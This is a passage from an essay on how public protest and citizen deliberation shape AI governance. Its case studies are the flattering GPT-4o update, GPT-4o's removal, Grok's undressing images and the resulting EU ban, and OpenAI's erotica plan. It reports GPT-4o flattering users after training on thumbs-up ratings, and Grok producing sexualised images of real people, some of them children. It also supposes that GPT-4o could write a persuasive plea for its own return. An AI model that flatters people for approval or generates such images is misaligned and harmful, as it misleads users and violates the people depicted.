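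OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened its safeguards against flattery. Users in trials had seemed to like the new version. A man who is told that his business plan is brilliant may well click "thumbs up", and only realise that the praise is worthless when he sees other people's plans receiving it too. Users' private ratings had helped to produce behaviour that they rejected once they discussed it in public.

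Another protest followed on 7 August, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users found the new model cold, and some of them said they had lost a friend. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back. OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer. But the company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT about six months later, in February 2026.

The users who complained in April and August wanted different things. Their demands are compatible, because a chatbot can be friendly without calling every idea brilliant, but a developer that simply responded to the most recent complaints might swing between the two. Neither protest can show what most of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users wanted, because the people who protested were those who felt most strongly.

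In both cases OpenAI made the decision, and the immediate result was a change to one product. The April episode may have had a wider effect by making flattery a familiar complaint about chatbots in general. But researchers had already studied the problem for years, so if other companies developed better tests for it, the protest wouldn't necessarily be the cause.

### From altered photographs to a European ban

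Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by its sister company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Most of the targets were women, and some were children. Governments in several countries condemned the images, and ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* mentions the criticism of xAI that January. X first restricted image generation to paying subscribers. In mid-January, after about two weeks, it said Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Journalists soon found that Grok could still produce some of these images.

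The European Union was already revising its AI Act, mainly to give companies more time to comply. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include a ban on AI-generated intimate images, but legislators added one after the outcry. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the revised law took effect on 27 July, and its bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material apply from 2 December 2026.

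The order of events suggests that the reaction to Grok mattered, but there was already pressure for such a ban. Campaigners had complained for years about apps that undress people in photographs, and in May 2025 the United States had made it a crime to publish such images without consent. The scandal probably persuaded legislators to act sooner, and they could conveniently add the ban to a law that was already being revised.

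The scandal also probably didn't create a new public value. Most people would surely have objected in 2020 too if a stranger had published a fake nude photograph of them. AI made such pictures much easier to produce, and legislators saw from the scandal that existing rules were not preventing this. The law changed because the public applied a value it already held to AI-generated pictures.

### When a survey and public pressure disagree

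Participants in OpenAI's survey supported erotica for consenting adults. In October 2025, two months after the company published the results, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. By late March 2026, OpenAI had dropped the plan.

Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) quotes two explanations for the retreat. Jessica Ji of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology points to growing public pressure over children's safety and mental health since OpenAI's announcement. Gus Hurwitz of the University of Pennsylvania thinks it was primarily a business decision, made when OpenAI did not want to worry investors. Both may be right, since public anger can make a feature bad for business. But if concern about investors was the main reason, OpenAI could revive the feature once investors had less influence.

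The survey's participants weren't a representative sample of ChatGPT's users, and OpenAI acknowledges that they judged erotica without considering children's safety or the risk of emotional dependence. Critics raised both subjects, so the public argument included a trade-off that the survey left out. The outcome therefore doesn't show that a vocal minority overruled a representative public.

### Speed, precision and who gets heard

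The table gives approximate times from the complaint, or the start of the consultation, to the change.

| Case | Time to change | Who decided | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec | At least six months, if the pilots were part of it | OpenAI | Wording of one company's rules |
| Flattering GPT-4o update | Three days | OpenAI | One product |
| Removal of GPT-4o | One day until OpenAI promised its return | OpenAI | One product, for about six months |
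| Erotica in ChatGPT | Five months | OpenAI | One planned feature |
| Altered photographs, first response | About two weeks | X and xAI | One product |
| Altered photographs, EU ban | Seven months to enter into force, eleven to apply | EU legislators | A rule for companies across the EU |

Protest was much faster than consultation, but the comparison slightly exaggerates its speed. In both disputes over GPT-4o, OpenAI could restore something it already had. When people want something new, such as an AI agent that identifies which purchases need approval, the company has to build and test it. Well-known successes also make protest look quicker than it usually is, because few people remember the complaints that a company ignored.

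Deliberation usually produces more precise advice than protest does. A forum can say that an agent should be free to compare prices but needs approval to pay, and explain why. Protesters tell a company that it has made a mistake, but they may not agree on a remedy. For example, some people who disliked the new ChatGPT model wanted the old one back, while others only wanted the new one to be friendlier.

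Random selection makes a forum more representative than a crowd of complainers, but a small forum can miss a serious harm that affects few people. If 1 percent of the population has had an experience such as finding a fake nude of themselves online, the chance that a 40-member assembly includes nobody with that experience is

$$0.99^{40} \approx 0.67.$$

The assembly could invite victims to speak, but its organisers would have to know about the problem first. Protest often reveals such a problem because the people affected have the strongest reason to complain, though those who are ashamed or frightened may stay silent.

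Neither process made a developer accountable in a strong sense. OpenAI explained why it rejected some of its participants' proposals and published the participants' responses as a dataset, so other researchers can check its conclusions. It also explained what had gone wrong with the flattering update. But nobody could have required it to follow the survey or restore GPT-4o. By contrast, European voters can remove legislators who pass a bad law, and a company that breaks the new ban will face penalties it can't waive.

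The two processes are open to different kinds of manipulation. Whoever organises a forum can influence it through the choice of questions, experts and participants, though outsiders can at least inspect those choices if the organisers publish them. A protest has no organiser whose choices could be inspected, and a rival company or a small group with automated accounts could make it look much larger than it is. The product in dispute can also affect the protest. If a user asks GPT-4o to help write a plea for its return, the result may sound more moving than anything he would have written himself.

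Companies can also misread an honest protest, because they hear most easily from people who pay for a product, use it every day and post about it online. They may not hear from someone whose photograph a stranger has used the product to alter, since that person may not use it at all.

### The charge of borrowed legitimacy

Companies that consult people about AI often say they want to earn the public's trust. Critics suspect them of trying to look democratic while keeping all the power. Abiri gives the most developed version of this argument, drawing on how social media companies responded when people questioned their right to regulate speech. They wrote rules in legal language, hired professional decision-makers and let users appeal. Meta went furthest with its Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions and publishes reasoned opinions, much as a court does.

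Abiri accepts that such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary. They help to justify how a company uses its power, but they don't justify its having that power. He cites the legal scholar Rory Van Loo, who argues that even with fairer procedures, a corporation's authority doesn't come from the consent of the people it governs.

The same objection applies to a forum on AI. Suppose a company invites 500 people to discuss its shopping agent, chooses the questions, adopts the recommendations that suit it and announces that the public helped to write the rules. Even if the 500 deliberated very well, neither they nor anyone else gave the company the right to choose among their recommendations. Customers who hear the announcement may wrongly believe that someone had the power to reject the company's decisions.

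Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, argues for company forums. Small groups of employees privately make rules that affect millions of people, and even well-intentioned teams miss things because of competitive pressure and their own blind spots. Through a forum, they can learn what informed members of the public think before they release a product. Siu's lab at Stanford runs many of these forums, so she has an interest in their success, but she also writes that "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and wants policymakers to create institutions that encourage companies to hold deliberations.

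Published results can also constrain a company a little, even if it never promised to follow them. Anyone could compare the 2023 forum's findings on companionship with the guidelines that Reuters uncovered two years later. Without the forum, critics would have had less evidence that Meta knew what people wanted. This works only if journalists learn the company's actual rules, which are often secret.

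The critics are right that a forum can't authorise a company to govern, but this doesn't make every forum a sham. A company that says "we asked 500 people and learned that they want an approval step" is claiming much less than one that says "the public approved our rules", and its claim may be accurate. Companies would make this difference clearer if they said before a forum on which questions they would accept its recommendations, whatever they were, and on which they would only consider them. South Korea's president let a deliberative poll decide whether to finish two reactors and accepted a result that he had campaigned against, whereas OpenAI reserved all its decisions for its own reviewers.

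Making every recommendation binding wouldn't solve the problem. OpenAI would have had to allow more political messages tailored to individuals because about 1,000 people recommended it without discussing the dangers. The rest of the public had given those people no more authority than it had given the company.

Abiri thinks the missing authority has to come from institutions that people already recognise, such as legislatures and courts. Companies could still write detailed rules, but within limits set by law. He also wants public rulebooks with a record of every change, reasons that ordinary people can understand, and an impartial body to hear their appeals. A successful appeal could change the rule as well as the individual decision. The public might still not accept the rules, since people who distrust a government may also distrust the laws it passes about AI.

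### Joining deliberation to public argument

Jane Mansbridge and colleagues argued in *A Systemic Approach to Deliberative Democracy* (2012) that no single democratic forum has to do everything well. A one-sided protest can draw attention to a problem that a balanced forum then examines. A legislature can act on the forum's advice and answer to voters for doing so. On this view, it makes more sense to judge how well the parts work together than to ask which one is best.

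The parliament of Belgium's German-speaking region set up an arrangement of this kind in 2019. A permanent council of 24 citizens chooses topics, including some that other residents propose, so public argument can affect the agenda. The council then convenes separate citizens' assemblies to discuss the topics. Parliament must debate each assembly's recommendations and give reasons if it rejects any.

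A regulator could adapt this arrangement to AI. If thousands of people complained that their AI agents bought things without asking, a standing citizens' council, independent of the developers, could convene an assembly. The assembly would hear from people who had lost money, people who were glad not to be interrupted, and engineers who could explain the drawbacks of an approval step. It might recommend requiring approval for any purchase over $50. Developers would then have 60 days to adopt the rule or explain publicly why not, and the legislature could make the rule compulsory if their reasons were poor.

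The assembly would be too slow for an emergency, but a company could withdraw a harmful feature at once and let the assembly decide later whether and on what terms to restore it. OpenAI could have handled the flattering update this way, withdrawing it within three days and then asking a random sample of users how much encouragement they wanted from a chatbot.

One assembly would also involve only a small share of a large country's people. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, estimate that organisers have held more than 1,000 such processes worldwide, but acknowledge that these are slow, expensive and hard to expand. They think assemblies are also valuable because members practise skills such as listening, weighing evidence and tolerating conflict. If schools, workplaces and pension funds held their own deliberations over many years, more people would have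 these skills when they argued about AI elsewhere. This would bring deliberation closer to Etzioni's local conversations. So far it is mostly a hope, though participants in America in One Room were still more interested in politics a year later.

Chwalisz and colleagues are wary of using AI to make deliberation cheaper. Some uses, such as translating for people who don't share a language, help participants do the work themselves, while others do it for them. Practitioners say that a language model's summary of a discussion, presented to participants as "what you said", puts a "layer of plastic wrap" between them and their own conclusions. OpenAI's automated method of drafting rules carries a similar risk, because participants never saw the rules the model drafted from their answers. The company could reduce the risk by sending participants the proposed wording before its reviewers made a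 decision.

Citizen assemblies and wider public debate can also be linked too tightly. Mansbridge and colleagues warn that parts of a democratic system can become so closely connected that they stop correcting each other. If protesters chose the topic, supplied all the witnesses and filled the public gallery, an assembly might simply repeat the protest. If the developer wrote the briefing and its chatbot answered participants' questions, the assembly might repeat the company's view. Organisers could let public complaints determine the subject while giving neither the complainants nor the company control over the lottery, the briefing or the choice of witnesses.
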